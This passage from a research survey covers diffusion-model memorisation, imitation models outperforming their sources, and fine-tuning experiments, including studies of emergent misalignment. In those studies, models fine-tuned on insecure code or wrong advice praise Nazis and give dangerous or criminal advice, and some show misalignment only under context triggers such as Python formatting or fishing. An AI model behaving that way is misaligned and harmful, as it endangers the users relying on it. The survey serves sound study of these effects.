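Marion and Wu think this rule largely explains why large diffusion models don't copy. To them, the harder question is what the models learn before copying would begin, and their experiments on small photographs suggest that common measurements are a poor way to study it. The usual measures of image quality compare the distribution of generated images with that of real ones. These measures gave almost the same results whether the real images came from the training set or the test set, even as a model changed from producing new images to producing copies. Before that change, quality improved, got worse and improved again. Marion and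 Wu could not identify why, and they did not see this pattern with a larger dataset.

Stopping training early also works less well than Favero and colleagues' results might suggest. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found a phase in which the loss on held-out images is still falling but the generated images are already unusually close to the training data. They trained the same network on two separate sets of images and compared how similar the outputs were to each other and to the training images. They attribute the effect to the network learning coarse structure first, in a way that hardly depends on the particular training sample, and finer features later, in a way that increasingly does. The usual criterion of stopping when held-out loss no longer falls may therefore not protect the privacy of people whose photographs are in the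 training set.

Kaiser and Kollmann use the term "structural memorization" for any systematic difference in how a model treats training images and unseen ones, whether or not it produces a copy. They found that well-performing models reconstruct noisy training images better than noisy validation images, mainly at intermediate noise levels. At very high noise, the best guess for any image is close to the overall mean, and at very low noise there is little noise to remove. As training went on, guesses made partway through generation also became closer to the training images relative to the validation images, although their similarity to the validation images did not fall.

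To explain this, Kaiser and Kollmann built a two-dimensional model with training points on a circle and replaced each point with a small bell curve. The blurred training set reproduced the pattern across noise levels. Blurring can't explain new faces, though, because blurring a stored portrait pixel by pixel gives a noisy portrait of the same person.

### Typical images go first

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found that diffusion models memorise their most typical training examples first. One might expect them to start with the strangest examples, since general rules predict those worst. The researchers generated strings of 16 symbols from a random grammar, in which a starting symbol expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels. Each symbol had four possible expansions,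 and at one level some expansions were much more common than others. They trained the models on 20,000 different strings out of the more than six billion that the grammar allows.

The models first learned the grammar and produced legal strings that were not in the training data. They later began copying training strings, starting with those made of common parts. Removing duplicates would not have prevented this, because every training string was already unique. The models had trained on the common parts many times because those parts also appeared in other strings. Datasets with a larger share of rare features took longer to memorise.

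As the models began to copy training examples, they produced the most common expansions more often than the grammar did and the rare ones less often. This finding is more relevant to complaints about AI writing, and Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call the overproduction "slop". They also found it in an image model trained on 10,000 celebrity portraits labelled for 40 attributes, such as baldness or lipstick. The model first copied portraits with common combinations of attributes. After it had learned to make good faces, but before it copied many portraits, its output drifted towards common combinations. This phase lasted longer in a smaller model.

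This mechanism makes output more typical without averaging any outputs. Each picture was still a distinct face, but features such as baldness no longer appeared at the right frequencies, which had been roughly right earlier in training. A model that matched the conditional distribution would produce bald celebrities as often as they occur in the data. Stopping training when the test loss began to rise generally avoided the problem, but stopping even slightly late could allow it.

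Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, describes another way a model can produce repeated outputs. As the training set grows, a diffusion model shifts from producing mostly copies to mostly new images. Near this transition, some of its outputs are unlike any training image but very similar to one another. Pham calls these spurious samples, a term from the study of associative memories, where a network that has stored too many patterns can settle on combinations of them. In a model with training points on a circle, they appeared when there were about nine points, as stable end points that matched none of them. Spurious samples made up only a small share of the generated images, but they show that repeated outputs need not be copies of training data.

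### What carries over to text

The timing result also holds for at least one kind of text model, so it doesn't depend on pixels or squared error. Favero and colleagues trained a text diffusion model with 165 million parameters, using training sets of 64 to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. The program hid some of the characters instead of adding noise to pixels, and the network gave a probability for each possible character in each gap. The model first improved on held-out text and later began to reproduce its training passages. The time at which this copying began was again proportional to the size of the training set.

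A diffusion model's blurred intermediate guesses have no direct equivalent in text. The average of two faces is still a picture, even if a poor one, so a diffusion model can output it and then refine it. A language model can average only the probabilities of two words, not the words themselves. In both cases, the averages come before the finished output, which can be as definite as any training example.

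The patch theory probably carries over least well to language models. Its closest equivalent would be a model that predicts from only the last few words and so stitches short training phrases together. Transformers can use all the preceding text through attention, and the theory's predictions became much less accurate for a network with attention. Consistency between distant parts also matters more in text than in images, since a single inconsistent line can invalidate a proof, while a picture of trousers with three legs is still recognisable.

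Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether ordinary language models also go through a phase of overproducing common features. They cite several studies in which language models disproportionately memorised rare or atypical texts, the reverse of what they found in their diffusion models. The results may differ because of the type of model or because of how researchers define a memorised passage. For instance, a test that requires a long verbatim match will not detect a model that merely overuses common phrases.

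## Experiments on models that imitate many people at once

A model that imitates many people is limited to their average skill only under certain conditions. The reason to expect such a limit is that a perfect model of human behaviour would make mistakes as often as people do. Researchers have tested this with models that imitate chess players of known strength and simulated writers whose knowledge the researchers could control.

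### A limit on plain sampling

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved one version of the limit. Their setting has k "experts", which means any sources of training data, however unskilled. For each input, an expert picked at random supplies the output, and every expert is equally likely to be picked. With unlimited data, a model that minimises cross-entropy learns exactly the mixture of the experts' distributions:

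q(y|x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x),

where fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives output y. Now give every output a score. An expected score is a sum of scores weighted by their probabilities, so the mixture's expected score R(q) is the average of the experts' expected scores:

R(q) = (1/k) · Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

A model that samples from this mixture unchanged can't beat the best expert, because an average can't exceed the largest of its inputs. In this setting, a model that matches the conditional distribution perfectly does have average skill.

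Lowering the temperature, which concentrates output on the most probable options, can break the limit. Suppose that in a chess position the right move has a probability of 0.4 and six different errors have 0.1 each. Plain sampling finds the right move 40% of the time, while choosing the most probable move finds it every time. But if the 60% of players who go wrong all make the same error, that error becomes the most probable move.

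| Temperature | Right moves, six different errors | Right moves, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy at temperature 1 is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to predict whether a lower temperature will help. That depends on whether the people the model imitates make the same mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts. It can do better than a vote in which each expert names one favourite. Suppose one expert plays the right move with probability 0.4 and error A with 0.6, while another plays the right move with 0.4 and error B with 0.6. Each expert favours an error, so the right move would get no votes. Averaging the two distributions gives the right move 0.4 and each error 0.3, so low-temperature sampling favours the right move.

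The experts can also be bad at most subjects. For example, there might be ten experts and ten equally common subjects, with each expert always right about a different subject and picking at random from 20 possible answers on the rest. For any question, the right answer gets a probability of 0.1 from the specialist and 0.045 from the other experts' guesses, or 0.145 in total, while each wrong answer gets 0.045. A model that samples from these probabilities is right 14.5% of the time, the same as each expert overall, but a model that picks the most probable answer is always right. Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this. They also proved that a model can beat its training data even when it comes from a single expert, if that expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random.

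### Chess with a rating cap

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. A rating is an estimate of playing strength based on results. Under the standard formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. The models learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. Their training data did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings.

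Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its lower levels. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At temperature 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, although a later analysis in the paper puts the first at about 1450. The model trained only on games by players rated below 1000 therefore played far better than any of them, but only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model with the cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

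The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move the first model made, and after moves sampled from the same positions at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. Weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder loses the game. If different players blunder in different ways, choosing the most probable move avoids most of the blunders.

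Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its training data were less diverse. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, players' choices varied most in the dataset capped at 1000 and least in the one capped at 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. This is plausible, but there are only three datasets, and the measure includes variety among good moves as well as among errors. All three models may also have been unable to play much above 1500, because a small network that has to reconstruct the board from text will make mistakes of its own.

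The experiment also departs from the theory because most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, which leaves one recorded move and nothing to vote on. Low temperature can help there only if the network treats similar positions alike and pools what different players did in them, so the "vote" depends on how the network generalises. Zhang and colleagues found that games with similar prospects tended to lie close together in the network's internal representation, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

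### Other chess models

The developers of Maia, an earlier family of chess networks, had noticed the same effect. They trained nine versions, each on games by players of a particular strength from 1100 to 1900. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version played above the level of its training data. They compared Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to average out. They also said it was meant to make the "average move" for that level, presumably the most common one.

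Not all mistakes averaged out. When a player made a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen undefended, Maia predicted the exact blunder more than 25% of the time. Some blunders are therefore common enough to be predictable, and voting does not remove an error that most players at that level make.

A test against human opponents gives mixed support. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a transformer that receives both players' ratings as part of its input. Several versions of Allie, along with Maia, played 7,483 online games against 2,412 people.

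| Allie's settings | Performance against players rated about 1100 | Performance against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's rating, plain sampling | 1134 | 2136 |
| Rating of 2500, always the top move | 1799 | 2260 |

With plain sampling at the opponent's rating, Allie was about as strong as the 1100-rated players it was imitating, as expected of a faithful sampler. The version that chose the top move was much stronger against the same players, but it was also set to a higher rating, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the top move.

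Neither version matched the strongest players. A sampler with the exact conditional distribution for players rated 2500 would have played at about 2500, so the network must have learned an inexact version of it. Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes a network that can represent any distribution. Strong players' moves depend on calculating several moves ahead, and a network may not be able to reproduce that in a single pass. (Allie did reach 2528 against these opponents when it could search through possible continuations.)

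### Sharpening in language models

Low temperature can also make language models more accurate. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, on 500 competition mathematics problems. It solved 49.6% with plain sampling and 69.0% at a low temperature. Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens raised this to 74.8%. On a test of general helpfulness, however, low temperature reduced the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 7.05 to 5.29. The experiments didn't measure how good the people who wrote the training text were at mathematics, so the results show that sharpening can remove errors but not that the model surpassed its sources.

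Karan and Du could only approximate the sharpened distribution over whole answers. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that neither Karan and Du's method nor later ones get close to that distribution with a realistic amount of computation. They largely reproduced the gains with a simpler method that generates several answers in parallel and repeatedly keeps the partial answers that are most probable under the base model. They also trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely, but this improved on ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task reasonably well. The chess example suggests the same pattern, because concentrating on likely answers helps only when those answers tend to be right.

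*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that shared errors also limit the accuracy of votes between language models. It finds that having several models judge a set of candidate answers works because their errors are partly independent. A formula based on measured properties of the models, with nothing fitted to the individual tests, predicted the accuracy of the consensus on seven tests with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

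### Simulated writers

Real players and writers differ in too many ways to isolate what makes a model better than its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, therefore simulated the experts. They distinguish three ways in which a model can do better than the best of them:

- *Denoising* removes errors that differ from one expert to another.
- *Selection* gives more weight to whichever experts know about the question.
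- *Generalisation* combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could.

Abreu and colleagues invented about 25,000 people, places and other entities, and 54,500 facts connecting them, such as where someone died or who governs a place. Because the entities were fictional, these facts couldn't have appeared in a language model's earlier training data. The team simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, held false beliefs about others, and wrote paragraphs based on what they believed. The researchers then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the paragraphs and had it complete the facts.

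In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as the individual experts, as the theorem requires.

Experts who are each wrong 80% of the time can together produce such accurate answers because their errors are scattered. For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the right answer. If the other 80 scatter their errors over 40 entities, each wrong answer gets about two votes. The number of experts matters, because with only three of them, the chance that at least two know a given fact is about 10%. But the assumption that errors are scattered matters more. Real people get their false beliefs from one another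 and from the same misleading sources, so their errors are much less scattered than these.

### Giving weight to the right expert

Selection works differently, and it can beat the best expert even at temperature 1. The theorem about plain sampling assumed that every expert was equally likely to supply the output for any input. In practice, lawyers write more of the text about law, and cryptographers write more of the text about cryptography. Let g(a|x) be the probability that expert a wrote the text, given that it is about x. With two experts, a and b, the mixture's expected score on x is

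g(a|x) · rₐ(x) + g(b|x) · r_b(x),

where rₐ(x) and r_b(x) are the experts' own expected scores. For the mixture to beat a overall, the average of g(b|x) · (r_b(x) − rₐ(x)) must be positive. To beat b, the average of g(a|x) · (rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) must be positive. Adding these together gives Abreu and colleagues' condition:

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0.

In other words, the expert who is better on a question must tend to be the one who writes more about it.

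Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. If half the questions come from each field, both score 60% overall.

| Share of a field's text by its specialist | Accuracy of plain sampling |
|---|---|
| 80% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 42% |

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. It would still hold if the lawyer answered 80% of cryptography questions correctly and the cryptographer 85%, with the specialists still writing 80% of the text in their fields. But overall, the mixture would be right 81% of the time and the lawyer 85%.

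Selecting among the experts requires weights that change with the input. If the weights were the same for every question, the model would be a fixed average of the experts and could not score higher than the best one.

Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert knowledge of 1% or 10% of all the facts, spread unevenly across the clusters. An expert who knew a share s of a cluster wrote down a fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α), where α controlled how far experts kept to what they knew. With α = 1, an expert who knows 90% of a cluster is 18 times as likely to write down a given fact from it as one who knows 5%, but with α = 0.8 only about four times as likely. With enough experts, the trained model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved as α increased. Voting probably contributed too, because by default the researchers scored the model's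 most probable answer.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives examples of subjects where the condition fails. People who write a lot about astrology mostly believe in it, and the same may be true of conspiracy theories. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos, it gave a straightforward list of traits. On such subjects, a model that follows the most prolific writers could do worse than the average person.

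Knowing who wrote each example could reduce this problem. *REALM* (2026) points out that ordinary imitation treats everyone as equally expert, and instead estimates each person's expertise during training by treating their labels as a mixture of the right answer and a random guess. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' noisy expert, but with a separate error rate for each person. The method needs no information about who is reliable, but it assumes errors are random, so it could mistake a group of people who share a misconception for experts.

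### Chess models that play down to the context

Conditioning can also lower a model's performance. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that a chess network's internal activity contains an estimate of the players' skill. When a game began with 20 random moves, the estimate was nearly always low, presumably because the opening resembled weak play. Adding a vector representing high skill to the network's activity raised its win rate in these games by up to 2.6 times. The same change helped only slightly in games with a normal opening.

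Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied how a low rating in the input affects the internal activity of Maia-2, a single transformer that predicts moves for chess players of any strength. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher ones. Simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity with about 96% accuracy. The accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting.

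The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer to choose the best move. On new positions of the same kind, accuracy at the lowest settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network therefore already had most of what it needed to find the good move, even when it predicted a blunder. Maia-2 already found all the target moves at its highest setting, so this is not evidence that it could surpass the strongest players it imitates. But it does show that the average quality of a model's imitations can be a poor guide to what the model can do.

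### Combining facts from different experts

Denoising and selection produce answers that at least one expert might have given. Cunningham's strictest definition of superhuman performance is doing better on each question than the person who is best at it. He argues that reducing noise and combining specialists can't achieve this. As of 2023, he had not found a clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no human could.

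Abreu and colleagues created such questions from pairs of facts. Answering "What is the award received by the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis?" requires knowing who the screenwriter was and which award that person received. In the test questions, the two facts always belonged to different experts. The training data contained the individual facts and 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both parts. For this harder task, they used a one-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.2.

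| Method | Accuracy on questions that combine two experts' facts |
|---|---|
| Guessing from simple statistics | 20% |
| Training on all 80,000 two-step examples | 34% |
| Also rephrasing the individual facts in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate answer first | over 60% |

The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, so their failures came from combining them. Their 34% accuracy was still well above chance and rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, which a literal mixture of the experts could not have achieved.

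The training loss doesn't determine the answers either, since these questions are outside the support of the training data. Abreu and colleagues attribute the result to a preference for simple solutions. A lookup table for the two-step examples would need 80,000 entries. Looking up one fact and using the result to look up another requires storing only the 54,500 individual facts, plus a mechanism of fixed size for combining them. A network with a strong enough preference for the simpler solution should learn to combine facts and then answer the new questions correctly.

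By that count, composition was the simpler solution unless its fixed overhead was very large, yet the model still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. The number of entries in a table is therefore a poor measure of how easily a transformer will learn a solution. These networks seem to have difficulty doing both lookups in one pass without writing anything down, and preliminary tests suggested that larger models would be only slightly better at it. Writing out the screenwriter's name turns the problem into two separate lookups. Abreu and colleagues point out that this reduces generalisation to selection, because some expert knew the answer to each step.

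This gives a model a way to reach conclusions that none of its sources had reached, provided those conclusions follow from facts the sources knew. Abreu and colleagues' framework does not cover the discovery of entirely new skills. Zhang and colleagues likewise stress that a model's ability to remove errors from human chess is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

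## Fine-tuning experiments on large language models

The models in Abreu and colleagues' experiments had to combine facts that their training text stated outright. Other experiments test whether a model can learn something that no training document states, such as the identity of a city or the intentions of a programmer. They use *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. The researchers fine-tune the model on a narrow dataset and then ask it about something else.

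If a network's output is an average of its training examples, weighted by how closely they resemble the input, new examples should mainly change its answers to similar inputs. For example, fine-tuning on 6,000 pieces of code should change the code it writes but barely affect its advice about money.

A model that infers what kind of source produced its data should change much more widely. In a mixture of writers, each writer a has a weight. New data D multiply that weight by the probability that this writer would have produced them:

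p(a|D) ∝ p(a) · p(D|a).

Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.99 to careful programmers, who answer an ordinary request with insecure code 5% of the time, and 0.01 to saboteurs, who do so 50% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of a saboteur by ten, so after three examples the saboteurs' weight is about 0.91. If saboteurs also give harmful answers to half of all other questions, and careful programmers never do, the rate of harmful answers to those questions rises from 0.5% to about 45%, although none of the new examples included them. If users had asked for insecure code, both kinds of writer would have supplied it, and the weights would have stayed the same.

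Marks and colleagues call this the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view and think it is somewhat too strong. Gradient descent doesn't calculate these weights, so the formula is only a guide to what to look for. A broad change wouldn't refute Domingos's theorem either, because insecure code and a harmful answer could be similar under a learned kernel. The experiments can, however, test the simpler idea that a training example has little influence on inputs that look nothing like it.

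### Inferring a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and five disguised places. Labels such as "City 50337" replaced the names Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. No single document was enough to identify a place. The distances were slightly noisy, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the disguised place, so the model couldn't just pick a nearby one.

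After about 5,000 examples per place, the models named the right city 56% of the time, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. They gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The training answers were all distances and directions, so blending them could not have produced the name of a food.

The models did worse on a question much closer to their training. Their average error was 283 kilometres for distant cities, but it was larger for cities less than 2,000 kilometres away. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble producing distances outside the range they had trained on. A model could therefore correctly identify a place as Paris and still give an inaccurate distance from it to a nearby city.

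In another task, the models trained only on individual coin tosses. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 tosses for 90% confidence. The models often gave the wrong answer when asked about the bias, but from the probability they assigned to 80%, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. Models that trained on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, each given a random six-letter name, could write out most of the simpler definitions. In a separate run on addition and subtraction with larger constants, models did well even on functions like x + 883.

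The models might have worked out the answer only when asked, by recalling stored examples. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. The model essentially failed on the cities and coins tasks, so the inference probably took place during fine-tuning. They describe the ability as unreliable. Their datasets also contained little except clues, which made the task easier than it would be with ordinary text. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models.

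### Bad code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues (2025) found the best-known example of a broad change and named it *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, which the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate because the researchers chose the eight questions afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out.

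Fine-tuning on a control dataset of secure code did not cause broad misalignment. In another control, the user asked for the same vulnerable code for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The saboteur calculation gives the same result. If only the resemblance between pieces of code mattered, the two insecure datasets should have had nearly the same effect.

Researchers at OpenAI extended the finding beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. Training on wrong answers in any one subject produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to get money quickly. Subtle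 errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. One might expect this if the data are evidence about their source, since a subtle error looks more like deliberate deception. However, the researchers also filtered out more absurd replies from the models trained on absurd errors, which may have affected the comparison.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer it generated. Copying the style of a malicious text therefore can't be the whole explanation.

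Later replications have been less consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, only two became misaligned in both training runs on insecure code, and three more did in one run. Larger models tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect. The type of data also matters. In work they cite, a 32-billion-parameter model gave about 42% misaligned answers after medical fine-tuning and none after training on insecure code.

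They also found that misalignment appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, after about a thousand examples, but had not yet become significantly misaligned. The saboteur calculation needed only three examples, so fine-tuning isn't literally doing that calculation. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable product of overtraining.

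Nadaf's measurements suggest that the change may begin before it becomes visible. He calculated how much the first training step would increase a model's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions. This calculation is closely related to the tangent kernel in Domingos's proof, because it compares the gradient for the training data with the gradient for an unrelated output. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, insecure code pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers than the same code with an educational request did. Intent therefore made a difference from the first step, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets shared. Ordinary chat data pushed slightly harder than insecure code after Nadaf adjusted for gradient size.

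After 375 steps of fine-tuning, Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter models gave between 1.8% and 5.2% misaligned answers when trained on insecure code and between 4.5% and 8.0% when trained on the educational version. The comparison between these two datasets, the most informative control in the original study, therefore failed to replicate at this size.

### Misalignment that depends on the context

The educational data is also a weaker control in larger models than it first seemed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the training requests, for example by stating an educational purpose.

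Fine-tuning on insecure code diluted with ordinary helpful conversations produced the same pattern. The models seemed well aligned on the usual questions, but not when the prompt also included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, usual prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
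| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, every training example was a recipe, and only fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a remark about a fishing trip were misaligned.

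These results support part of each prediction. Resemblance to the training data determines when the bad behaviour appears, as the averaging description would suggest, but the behaviour goes well beyond bad code or poisonous recipes. A mixture of sources is consistent with both observations if the weight on a malicious source depends on the context, just as the weight on a legal expert can rise when the question is about law. The results count against the idea that fine-tuning gives the model one new character that it shows in every context.

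The results of the original emergent misalignment experiment may not fully carry over to ordinary training, in which bad examples are usually a small minority. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that when ordinary chat made up half of the fine-tuning data, only one of six small models showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that purely narrow data are an unrealistic stand-in for full training. Work by Dubiński and colleagues suggests, however, that a low rate on standard questions doesn't show that the effect has gone.

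### Why the change is broad

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through the characters that a model learns to imitate from its original training text. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than others to be malicious, so training a model to do this makes its Assistant character more like a malicious person.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, to find what fine-tuning had changed in GPT-4o. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was more active in all the misaligned models. Adding it to the original model's activity made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar method on four open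 models and reached misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents from a training collection for text connected with the relevant features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Before fine-tuning a model on bad data, Nadaf identified a set of directions in its internal activity that distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But removing the identified directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the data were meant to teach, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn that behaviour without the broader misalignment.

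Perhaps the broad lesson is easier to learn than the narrow one, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites a finding that it is. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned on other questions. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's success with early stopping, because a model whose training is stopped early usually hasn't fitted the data as closely.

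*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona explanation doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character can account for all of the model's behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, in eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles across these behaviours. If every dataset brought out the same malicious persona, the profiles should have been more alike. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, because the rival explanations rest on experiments with different models and data.

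Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model broadly. In later work, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues explain this by treating the archaic names as evidence about when the speaker lived. This example is in some ways clearer than insecure code, because a general loss of safety training might make a model more harmful but wouldn't make its facts consistent with an earlier century.

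### Facts that don't reverse

In other cases, fine-tuned models generalise far less than a human reader would. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
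|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given the description of a film director, the models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models, more data and extra facts given in both orders did not help. Yet models can easily reverse such a statement if it is in the prompt, so they are capable of the inference.

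GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry on real facts. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but identified the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence, because they didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

The next-token loss helps explain the failure. When a sentence starts with a name, the model learns to predict the description from the name, but not the reverse. The new data therefore don't determine the probability of the name given the description, and inductive bias would have to supply it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on one reversal task where Llama, an ordinary next-token model, scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu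 and colleagues got far better reversals by also training on text in reverse order, with names kept intact.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether such remedies teach a model that the two statements express one fact. They trained the model to fill in hidden parts of sentences. This produced correct reversals, but only if the hidden parts sometimes included the name that the model would later have to supply. When they never hid that name, accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where they could run the test. The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse were as far apart as those of unrelated facts, or nearly so, which suggests that the model stored them separately.

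One of the datasets contained 20,000 facts, and the training data gave all but 200 of them in both directions. A small transformer trained on it from scratch to predict the next token got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right, even though the simple rule that every relation reverses fitted the data.

This result is hard to reconcile with a model that updates a unified picture of the world whenever it learns something, but it may be compatible with the inferences about Paris and about malicious programmers. In those experiments, the model had already learned a lot about the city or the character, and fine-tuning only had to connect the new data to what it had learned. Reversing an invented fact requires a new link, from a description to a name the model has never had to produce. Treutlein and colleagues similarly suggest that their models could run learned functions backwards because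 the functions were simple and the models could already invert such functions. The distinction isn't perfect, because their models could also give a function's invented name from its definition, which looks like the kind of reversal that failed for celebrities.

### Prompts as evidence about their source

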